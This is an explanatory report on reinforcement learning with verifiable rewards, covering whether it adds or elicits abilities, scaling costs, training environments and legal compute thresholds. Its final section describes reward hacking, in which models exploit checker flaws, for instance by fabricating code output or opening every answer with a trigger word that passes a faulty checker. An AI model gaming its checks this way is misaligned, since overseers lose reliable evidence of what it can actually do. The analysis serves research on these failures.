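*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models without any mathematics problems. The models received strings of random tokens, and their responses were scored at random. The outcome depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and this pattern appeared in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. The likely explanation is that the instruction made the models produce mathematical reasoning, and some of the random updates happened to reinforce it.

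A gain of 20 or 30 points on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything new. In the Tsinghua comparison too, if Qwen models had memorised some of the test problems, their base versions would score too well at high $k$, and the ceiling would look higher than it is. The models are less likely to have memorised the LiveCodeBench tasks, which date from August 2024 to January 2025, and the base model overtook the trained one on those as well.

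### Objections to the measure

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with some of its verdicts checked by hand. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

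They also explain why training with a checker that grades only final answers can still improve reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time, and the model reasons correctly in 30% of its attempts. The average score is then 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. In a large group, attempts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of about +1.00 and attempts with faulty reasoning about −0.43, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more frequent. The argument assumes only that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. The same increase would occur if RLVR only drew out existing abilities, so the argument doesn't show whether the model gains new ones.

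Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They read their base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems in the school-level set and 5 of 6 on the AIME. They also removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without working them out, and the curves for the remaining 18 still crossed. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing a full set of unit tests by luck is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the base models' lead in mathematics, but they cannot account for all of it.

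In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but question what this means. If a model succeeds once in 8 attempts, its estimated success rate is one eighth, which puts its pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More practice on that task can hardly raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of solutions and make it lose others. Most updates in standard RLVR are practice on tasks like this. In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the 5th to the 20th pass over the problems raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

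The total number of problems a model can solve may therefore fall even as it learns to solve new ones. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, because the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it produces a correct one.

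Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal from such a group, but they gave each failure a fixed penalty, which lowers the probability of the failed attempts and so raises that of everything else. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, and by at most 0.4 points on the other three benchmarks.

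Failing 256 times also does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some successes that look new after training may therefore come from abilities the model already had but showed too rarely to detect. Chen and colleagues analyse this sampling noise, but no finite number of attempts can distinguish a very rare ability from an absent one.

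### Longer training and better teachers

The Tsinghua runs were short, and RLVR might need more time to produce new abilities. NVIDIA's ProRL project tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its first version trained for 2,000 steps. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes the second, which went past 3,000 steps in five domains, including mathematics and programming. To keep the model's outputs varied, the developers allowed larger increases than decreases in token probabilities. The penalty term keeps the model close to a reference copy, which they also updated to match the current model every 200 to 500 steps.

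NVIDIA reports that both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising, and that the model reached strong success rates on some tasks where its starting model had always failed. This is the most direct evidence against the Tsinghua result, because the same measure moved in the opposite direction. However, NVIDIA was evaluating its own method, and DeepSeek had already trained the starting model on worked solutions written by the much larger R1, so it was not a plain base model.

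Training on another model's solutions (distillation) clearly adds abilities. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every $k$. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) reports a very small experiment that compared training on worked answers with RLVR for diagnosing faults in AI training runs. Worked answers raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on the hard tasks from 0.309 to 0.828. Sixty steps of GRPO alone raised it to only 0.325, and GRPO after the worked answers added nothing measurable on these tasks.

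Those sixty steps came to 7,680 attempts, compared with 5.3 million in DeepSeek's run, so the result is weak evidence about long training. But Sagtani and Garg found a plausible obstacle. On most of the hard tasks that the model still got partly wrong, its three test attempts received identical scores, which would give GRPO little training signal.

Distillation does not remove the ceiling on the strongest models' abilities. A small model can learn from a larger one, but the strongest model has no better model to learn from, and people can write worked solutions only to problems they can solve. For problems people can't solve, a developer has to rely on the model's own attempts.

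### Experiments with known pretraining

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what its Qwen models were trained on, so outsiders can't be sure which skills the models lacked before RLVR. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training models from scratch. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on problems of different lengths. An answer counted only if every intermediate step was correct, so lucky guesses at the final answer did not count.

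On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, as it would if it only drew out existing abilities. But RLVR on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. RLVR on problems that were already easy or far too hard did not reliably produce such gains.

A second experiment varied the pretraining data. The researchers wrote problems with the same structure in two settings, such as a zoo and a school, and made one setting rare or absent in pretraining. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, RLVR on both settings did not make the model competent in it. When it made up 1%, all of it the simplest two-operation problems, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

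Zhang and colleagues offer the best available explanation for the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested skills that pretraining had already covered, so RLVR had little to add. RLVR can teach a model to combine known steps into longer chains than it has seen, as long as the model sometimes succeeds, but pretraining must supply the steps. If so, RLVR could still deepen reasoning about familiar material under a data wall, but it would help much less with unfamiliar subjects. The 1% threshold should not be applied to real models, which train on text far more varied than arithmetic problems in two settings.

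Experiments on larger models partly agree. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second uses the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RLVR on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are averages over 8 attempts, so the gains may partly reflect greater reliability. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than in training, and with arrangements of operations they had not practised.

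*OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. Practising combinations seems to teach a model to combine skills, which practising each skill separately often fails to do.

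The models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards. The largest have 32 billion parameters, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Wen and colleagues attribute the small sizes to the cost of RLVR. A stronger base model gives RLVR more to build on, so the ceiling could rise faster than these results suggest. Alternatively, a large model could be pretrained on so much text that elicitation accounts for nearly all of its gains.

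### What mathematics at the frontier can show

By October 2026 the leading closed models were solving mathematics problems far harder than any in these experiments. Those successes are weak evidence about whether RLVR adds abilities or draws out existing ones, because they may have come from a better base model, more RLVR or more computing power spent on the problem, and companies rarely report these contributions separately. Nesov raised this difficulty about OpenAI's early reasoning models in *Slowdown After 2028*. He thought it very likely that o1 was based on GPT-4o and o3 on GPT-4.1, in which case the improvement from o1 to o3 does not measure what RLVR added.

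The effect of computing power is especially hard to separate from the effect of training when a proof assistant can check the results. A base model with a 0.5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 1,000 independent attempts, and Lean would identify it. The proof could be new to mathematics even if the model had never trained against a checker. Formal verification establishes that the formal statement is true, but not how the model became able to prove it. To show where the ability came from, a developer would have to publish the base model's pass@k on the same problems, the amount of RLVR that followed, and the number of attempts behind each solution.

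A checker also makes an ability usable when the model rarely succeeds. Nesov pointed out that high pass@k often has little practical value, since a user cannot tell which of several hundred answers is right. In checkable domains a program can find the right answer, so anyone who can pay for enough attempts already has the ability. Raising the success rate from 1% to 90% cuts the expected number of attempts from 100 to about 1.1, so RLVR could make a dangerous skill about ninety times cheaper to use even if it only elicits existing abilities.

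### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

Reinforcement learning has created abilities from scratch in other settings. AlphaZero started with random parameters and no human games, and Nesov cites it as the example of what RLVR might do with more computing power.

Standard RLVR on language models differs from AlphaZero's training on Go in three relevant ways. First, a Go player chooses among at most 361 points, and every finished game has a result, whereas a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at each step, and almost all random sequences are nonsense. Yue and colleagues argue that a language model therefore needs its pretraining to get any reward at all, but that the same pretraining keeps its attempts close to what it already knows. Second, AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was and it always had both wins and losses to learn from, while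 the difficulty of a fixed mathematics problem does not adjust to the model. Third, AlphaZero searched ahead at every move and learned from the search's result, which was usually better than its first choice, and standard RLVR has no such step.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, is a closer precedent. It combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method and used Lean as the checker. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but took up to three days on them, while contestants get nine hours for all six. For practice problems, DeepMind had a model translate a large collection of human problems into Lean. During the competition, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve, which gave it easier versions to learn from first. This supports the idea that training with a checker can improve a model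 well beyond its first attempts in mathematics. But AlphaProof began with human text and human problems, and Lean can check every step of a proof, which few other domains allow.

### How far the ceiling has been located

Nobody has measured the limit that pretraining sets on later improvement, and a base model's pass@256 is a poor estimate of it. Models trained with short, standard RLVR usually stay below that score, but NVIDIA's long runs and Zhang and colleagues' experiments exceeded it on some tasks. The clearest limit found so far is on material that pretraining hardly covered. No experiment has found where improvement stops for combinations of familiar skills, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes extending that improvement by ordering tasks so that the model always has some successes to learn from.

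A useful test would take one large base model and, without further pretraining, train it for many thousands of steps on tasks of rising difficulty. Researchers would then compare the trained model with the base model over thousands of attempts at problems written after pretraining ended. If the trained model kept solving more of the problems that the base model never solved, checkable skills would keep improving for some time after pretraining stopped. If it levelled off at the base model's high-$k$ score, Nesov's suspicion would be right, and the only progress left would be in getting trained models to solve on the first attempt what base models can solve once in several hundred.

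## What the training uses up instead of text

RLVR needs no new web pages, but it needs other scarce inputs. Developers pay for the computing power to generate millions of attempts. They also need a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty, and software in which a model can attempt them. How much of each they need depends on how much a model can learn from one attempt.

### How much one attempt can teach

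A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. The easier the result is to predict, the less it carries. At a success rate of $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which comes to 0.81 bits at 25%, 0.29 at 5% and 0.011 at 0.1%. The length of the attempt does not enter the formula. A model that writes a million tokens before the checker runs gets no more from the result than one that writes a hundred.

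Pretraining, by contrast, gives feedback on every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a token of text offers at most 16 bits to an untrained model and about 3 bits during most of pretraining, when the model can already predict much of what comes next. DeepSeek's R1 wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a typical competition problem, so it received less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens. Pretraining would then offer on the order of a million times as much information for the same computation.

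By the same arithmetic, the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's whole run could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining before it supplied about 44 trillion bits, roughly eight million times as much. Yet the run raised the model's AIME score about fivefold, so a bit from a checker can be worth far more than a bit from a web page. Ord allows for this, noting that whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while much of the information in web text concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty comment.

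Training can improve a model's math by changing as little as 26 bytes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) at Meta froze a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, 26 bytes in total, which adjusted the whole network through fixed random patterns. GRPO raised the model's score on the GSM8K school problems from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution gives a model no way to tell which of its features matter, so the model has to absorb all of them. When attempts are scored, the model can pick out the useful features because only those keep coinciding with success over many attempts.

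This counters the claim that RLVR is inefficient, but it also strengthens the case for elicitation. School mathematics can't fit into 26 bytes, so the training must have steered the model towards skills it already had, perhaps helped by similar problems in Qwen's pretraining data. Larger gains required larger changes to the model. With 196 trained numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model achieved 87% of the improvement that full training gave across six benchmarks. A version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which had more to gain, achieved only about 29%.

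Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt by scoring partial success or judging each step. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works on code because programming already comes with detailed feedback, and that a bare pass or fail discards most of it. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

He thinks RLVR succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so a gain on one benchmark usually came with gains elsewhere. He expects this to happen less as more of the training targets chosen tasks. If he is right, the shortage of information would hold back general ability, but a skill such as finding software flaws could still improve if developers train on it directly.

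### What more computing power buys

Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* turns from theory to measured results. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores. In one, about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from roughly 33% to 66%. In the other, letting the trained model use 100 times as much computing power on its answers raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for training is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the effect of 100 times as much computing power at the time of use would take twice as many tenfold increases in training, or 10,000 times as much. A later chart for o3 fits this, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% when training increased 10,000-fold.

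Ord also estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining, would require a million times as much reinforcement learning. The million-fold figure is the product of several rough estimates, so it is less reliable than the comparison within the charts.

The low information per attempt cannot explain the shallow slope by itself. If every gain from RLVR took 10,000 times as much computing power as the same gain from pretraining, the curve would move sideways on a logarithmic scale and keep its slope. The slope falls only if each lesson takes more computing power as training goes on, which happens when attempts get longer. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing power grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the computing power allows only ten times as many steps.

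Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), questioned how much anyone can conclude from OpenAI's charts. The charts have few data points, OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and o1 and o3 date from a time when reinforcement learning was too small an expense to be worth optimising. Epoch AI also disputes that running costs stay high. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model from April 2025 used 43 million tokens, while one from December 2025 used 5 million and cost about a third as much. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. Cheaper generation should lower the cost of RLVR too.

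The best public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by a single chip, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model practised on about 52,000 mathematics problems, and every 100 steps the researchers tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They found that the average score followed an S-shaped curve:

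$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$C$ is the computing power spent and $R_0$ the score at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing power that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose that a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, the midpoint is 10,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 1. The table compares this curve with a straight line through its first three points:

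| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 72.7% |

The last tenfold increase takes 900,000 GPU-hours and adds 3.2 points, but a developer who stopped at 100,000 hours might have seen no sign of the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in real runs the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most developers can afford, and that a straight line fits the earlier part about as well as a curve that levels off. In its tests, both predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the computing power used for fitting, but did less well on coding and planning. Forecasts of where gains from RLVR will stop therefore extrapolate much further than anyone has shown to be reliable.

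Khatri and colleagues did check their own curves over such a doubling. They fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000, and the later scores fell close to the prediction. From three repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about two percentage points.

Changes to training that required no new text also raised their ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches also raised it, as did allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, though the longer attempts slowed early progress. Many other popular refinements, which also required no new text, only brought the model to much the same ceiling sooner.

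A better base model also helped. Llama 4 Scout, a larger network, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A data wall that stopped base models from improving would remove one of the strongest ways to raise the ceiling. The experiments don't show what happens when developers keep adding new kinds of task, because each curve describes one model training repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks.

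### Whether the growth of 2025 to 2027 can repeat

Reinforcement learning at first used a very small part of the computing power spent on training. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's first R1 run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing power used for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had received about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining.

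Such increases are cheap only while the starting amount is small. In Ord's example, a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the pretraining budget. The total cost rises from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, a small increase for a noticeably better model. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

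Some observers conclude that the growth of RLVR between 2025 and 2027 is a one-time catch-up. On this view, progress sped up because reinforcement learning grew from almost nothing to the scale of pretraining, which no developer can repeat. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole training budget. That would still be fast, since training compute has grown about fivefold a year, but the additional speedup would end. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5.

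The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Meta, Google DeepMind and others, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work in February involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This fits a catch-up still in progress, since a share above one half cannot double again. But the figure covers only one supplier's projects and is weak evidence of how developers divide their chips.

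ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, reported later in 2026 that the advances from Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 came entirely from training after pretraining, because each pair shares a base model. If so, developers were still finding substantial gains there a year after Ord's essay. But the report does not give the amount of computing power used, and training after pretraining also includes imitation of other models' solutions. ChinaTalk notes that Mistral Large 4 gained mostly from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from imitation.

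Better tasks could in principle produce a second jump. Some people argued in 2025 that companies had increased computing power but trained on poor environments, so good ones would bring sudden progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was sceptical because companies had been acquiring better environments all along, and the existing trend already included the benefits.

The arithmetic behind the catch-up claim is sound. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much computing power as pretraining, nobody can keep multiplying it by ten at little cost. But gains in checkable skills may not fall back to their old pace, because better recipes and better tasks can raise scores without more computing power. Outsiders can't settle this unless developers publish how much of each model's improvement came from added computing power and how much from better recipes and tasks.

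### The trade in environments

Unlike a web page, a task stops being useful for training once a model always solves it. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped each problem that their model solved at least 90% of the time. Developers therefore need new and harder tasks as their models improve. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that provide them by building environments for skills such as browsing the web or making financial models in Excel. He takes this as evidence that AI is not close to learning as people do, since a person does not need a specially built practice environment for each piece of software.

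In ChinaTalk's example, an environment for making slides might consist of a working copy of PowerPoint and a marking scheme written by consultants and designers. Scale AI told Kantrowitz about similar work on banking websites, where the builder has to allow for almost every step a model might take. For coding, suppliers buy private software projects from companies. A project's history contains both the bugs and the engineers' repairs, so a supplier can restore the faulty version and have a program test whether the model's repair works.

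Prices are mostly secret, but the totals are large. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments over the following year. ChinaTalk found at least nine American suppliers with Chinese customers and put their data sales to Chinese AI developers at roughly half a billion dollars, an unspecified part of which is for environments. One supplier, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million annual revenue from China.

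Nearly all the cost of an environment is in making the first copy, and suppliers want to sell it widely before models improve too much to learn from it. An American developer may pay four or five times the usual price for exclusive use. Without an exclusive deal, competitors can buy an environment that others have already tested and avoid using computing power on faulty ones. Scarcity therefore protects the leading developers less than the high initial cost suggests. ChinaTalk also warns that coding environments help train models to find and exploit software flaws, and that few rules limit their sale.

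The second premise of the data wall argument, that training against checkers needs no more human text, is true only in a narrow sense. This training still uses private code, the working knowledge of professionals and the labour of people who build copies of software. Developers can buy more of these more easily than another ten trillion tokens of good web text, but the supply grows one domain at a time.

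### Tasks that models make for themselves

Developers could avoid this cost if models wrote their own tasks. Absolute Zero, a project that researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere published in 2025, went furthest in removing human material after pretraining. One model invented small programming puzzles and solved them. In some, it was given a program and had to predict the output for a given input or find an input that produced a given output. In others, it had to write a program from examples. A Python interpreter ran the code and checked the answers.

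The model earned a reward for inventing a puzzle only if it sometimes solved the puzzle itself, and the reward was larger the more often it failed. The puzzles could therefore get harder as the model improved, much as AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength. The training used no outside problems, yet the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on average in mathematics and coding than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples. The method still needed a good base model, and the gains rose with the base model's size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

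RLVE, another 2025 project, relied on people to build environments but automated the supply of problems within them. Each of its 400 environments could generate endless problems and adjust their difficulty to the model's success rate. The project started with one of the strongest 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, which had already been trained for a long time. Continuing the model's original training raised its average score on six benchmarks by only 0.49 points, while training on the 400 environments raised it by 3.37 points with less than a third of the computing power. The larger gain was still modest, but it suggests that the model could improve further even though it had little left to learn from its original tasks.

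In *RESYN*, He and colleagues also automated the building of the environments, including the checkers. All three projects worked mainly on self-contained puzzles whose rules fit on a page. A practice version of a company's network or an online shop has to reproduce thousands of details, and a model can supply only those it has learned from text or can find with tools. Errors in the checking program would also directly affect training. Automatic task-making has made practice problems easy to produce where a short program can state the rules, but these projects don't show whether it can do the same for realistic work lasting hours or days.

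### Why tasks lasting days cost more per lesson

Longer tasks make every part of RLVR more expensive. If generating a million tokens costs $5, sixteen attempts at a task cost 80 cents at 10,000 tokens each and $80 at a million tokens each. DeepSeek's run used about 333,000 groups of sixteen attempts. Generating them would cost about $270,000 at the shorter length and $27 million at the longer one, not counting the cost of updating the model.

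Long tasks also tend to have lower success rates. At a success rate of 1%, only 15% of groups of sixteen attempts contain a success, so the developer pays about $540 for each group the model can learn from. In a successful attempt, GRPO gives one good decision among a million tokens no more credit than the routine work around it, so training takes many more attempts to distinguish the two.

Time is the other constraint, because the model has to finish an attempt before it can learn from the result. In 90 days, a developer can run about 13,000 consecutive rounds of attempts if each attempt takes ten minutes, but only 90 if each takes a day. More chips allow more attempts in each round, but not more rounds. Khatri and colleagues' method lets updates run up to eight steps ahead of the model that generates the attempts. With day-long attempts, that might raise the total from 90 steps to about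 700, still far short of DeepSeek's 10,400.

A task that takes a week to attempt gives feedback slowly, even if a checker can score the result in a second. Developers can reduce this delay by dividing a long task into stages and scoring each one, or by training on tasks of a few hours and hoping that the skill carries over to longer ones. Dividing works when a program can measure progress, for example by counting the tests that a piece of software passes. It works less well when the early choices matter most and their quality is unclear until the end.

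### Whether legal thresholds count this training

Some laws use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶. If such laws counted only pretraining, a developer could shift computing power to RLVR and build a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

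As written, both laws avoid this gap. SB 53 expressly adds reinforcement learning and other later modifications to the original training run. The AI Act refers to cumulative computing power, and its recitals include activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A developer that spent 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and the same amount on reinforcement learning would reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceed both laws' thresholds, while pretraining alone would exceed only the European one.

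Counting operations still makes RLVR look smaller than it is. As ChinaTalk explains, how fast chips generate attempts depends mainly on how fast they can move data in and out of memory, so they perform fewer operations per hour than in pretraining. A developer might devote half its chip time to reinforcement learning but record well under half its operations there. The counts also leave out the quality of the environments, which can matter more for a particular dangerous skill than total computation.

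Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that trains someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's first R1 run used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. A company that trained an open model on cyber tasks with the same proportion of compute would fall far below the one-third threshold, however much the model improved.

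Neither threshold counts the computing power that customers use after release. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the consequences for regulation depend on whether the computing power for running a model is used by developers during training or by customers after release. RLVR is part of training, so the laws can count it. An attacker who runs a released model a thousand times and uses a checker to find the one success adds nothing to the model's training total.

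## Faulty checkers and models that exploit them

Like any program, a checker can have bugs. It may reject a correct attempt, for example because the model wrote 1/2 where the answer key has 0.5. It may also accept a wrong one, such as code that breaks only on inputs the tests don't cover. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct attempts that a checker rejects, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts.

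False rejections mostly waste effort. If a checker rejects half of all correct attempts, a model that solves a task 1% of the time is rewarded only 0.5% of the time. The share of 16-attempt groups with at least one rewarded success then falls from 15% to 8%.

False passes do more harm, especially on hard tasks. With a success rate of $p$, a false-pass rate of $f$ and no false rejections, the share of rewarded attempts that are actually correct is

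$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

A false-pass rate of 2% gives these results:

| Success rate on one attempt | Rewarded attempts that are correct | Groups of 16 with a correct attempt | Groups of 16 with a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 85% | 81% | 25% |
| 1% | 34% | 15% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.6% | 28% |

When the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the other 99 produce about two false passes. If the success rate is 0.1%, a group of attempts is about 17 times as likely to contain a false pass as a correct attempt. A model must learn from tasks this hard for RLVR to take it well beyond its base model.

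### Random errors and repeatable ones

Training can still work despite many false passes if they occur at random. On the 1% task in the table, a correct attempt is always rewarded, so its average advantage under GRPO is about +5.7. A wrong attempt is rewarded only 2% of the time, so its average advantage is about −0.06. Training therefore still favours the correct approach, even though most of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

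Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the general rule. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and

$$J = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-rejection rate}.$$

While $J$ is above zero, the model moves towards correct answers, and the errors mainly slow it down. At zero, the score is unrelated to correctness, and below zero the model learns to give wrong answers. An experiment corrupted the scores used to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, and the direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted.

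In practice, random errors often lower the final result too. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models in the same project trained at $J = 0.3$ scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. In another experiment the review covers, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the marks on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% of marks reversed.

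A developer who knows a checker's error rates can partly correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score $r$ with $(r-f)/(1-f-g)$, where $f$ is the false-pass rate and $g$ is the false-rejection rate. With 10% false passes and 20% false rejections, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, so wrong attempts average 0 and correct ones average 1. In a harder case, where false rejections depended on the format of the answer, uncorrected training lowered a small model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with this correction raised it to 31.2%.

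But a real test suite makes the same mistake every time, and a model can learn to trigger it. Suppose all the false passes on the 1% task come from one trick the model uses in about 2% of its attempts. The trick earns the same +5.7 as a correct solution and occurs twice as often. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several approaches always pass, the one that starts out most common eventually crowds out the rest, so the trick would displace the correct solutions.

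In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors by adding flaws to a perfect checker for sums of long decimals. In one run, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin its responses with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving because nearly every response passed. In another run, the word was "python". The model began writing code it could not run and making up the output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

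The outcome depended on how often the model used the word at the start, and on whether the attempts that contained it were better or worse than average. A checker that accepted answers slightly off in one direction made fewer mistakes before training than one that accepted errors in both directions, but it led to worse results. False rejections were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, but later.

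Using the perfect checker on one step in ten rescued most of the stalled runs, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two.

Accidental flaws in test suites may be milder than these planted ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other half used newer ones, about a hundred per task. After 400 steps, the weak tests had inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. Nearly half of the false passes were real bugs, yet they did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests seem to have rewarded the model's usual errors without teaching it to look for more.

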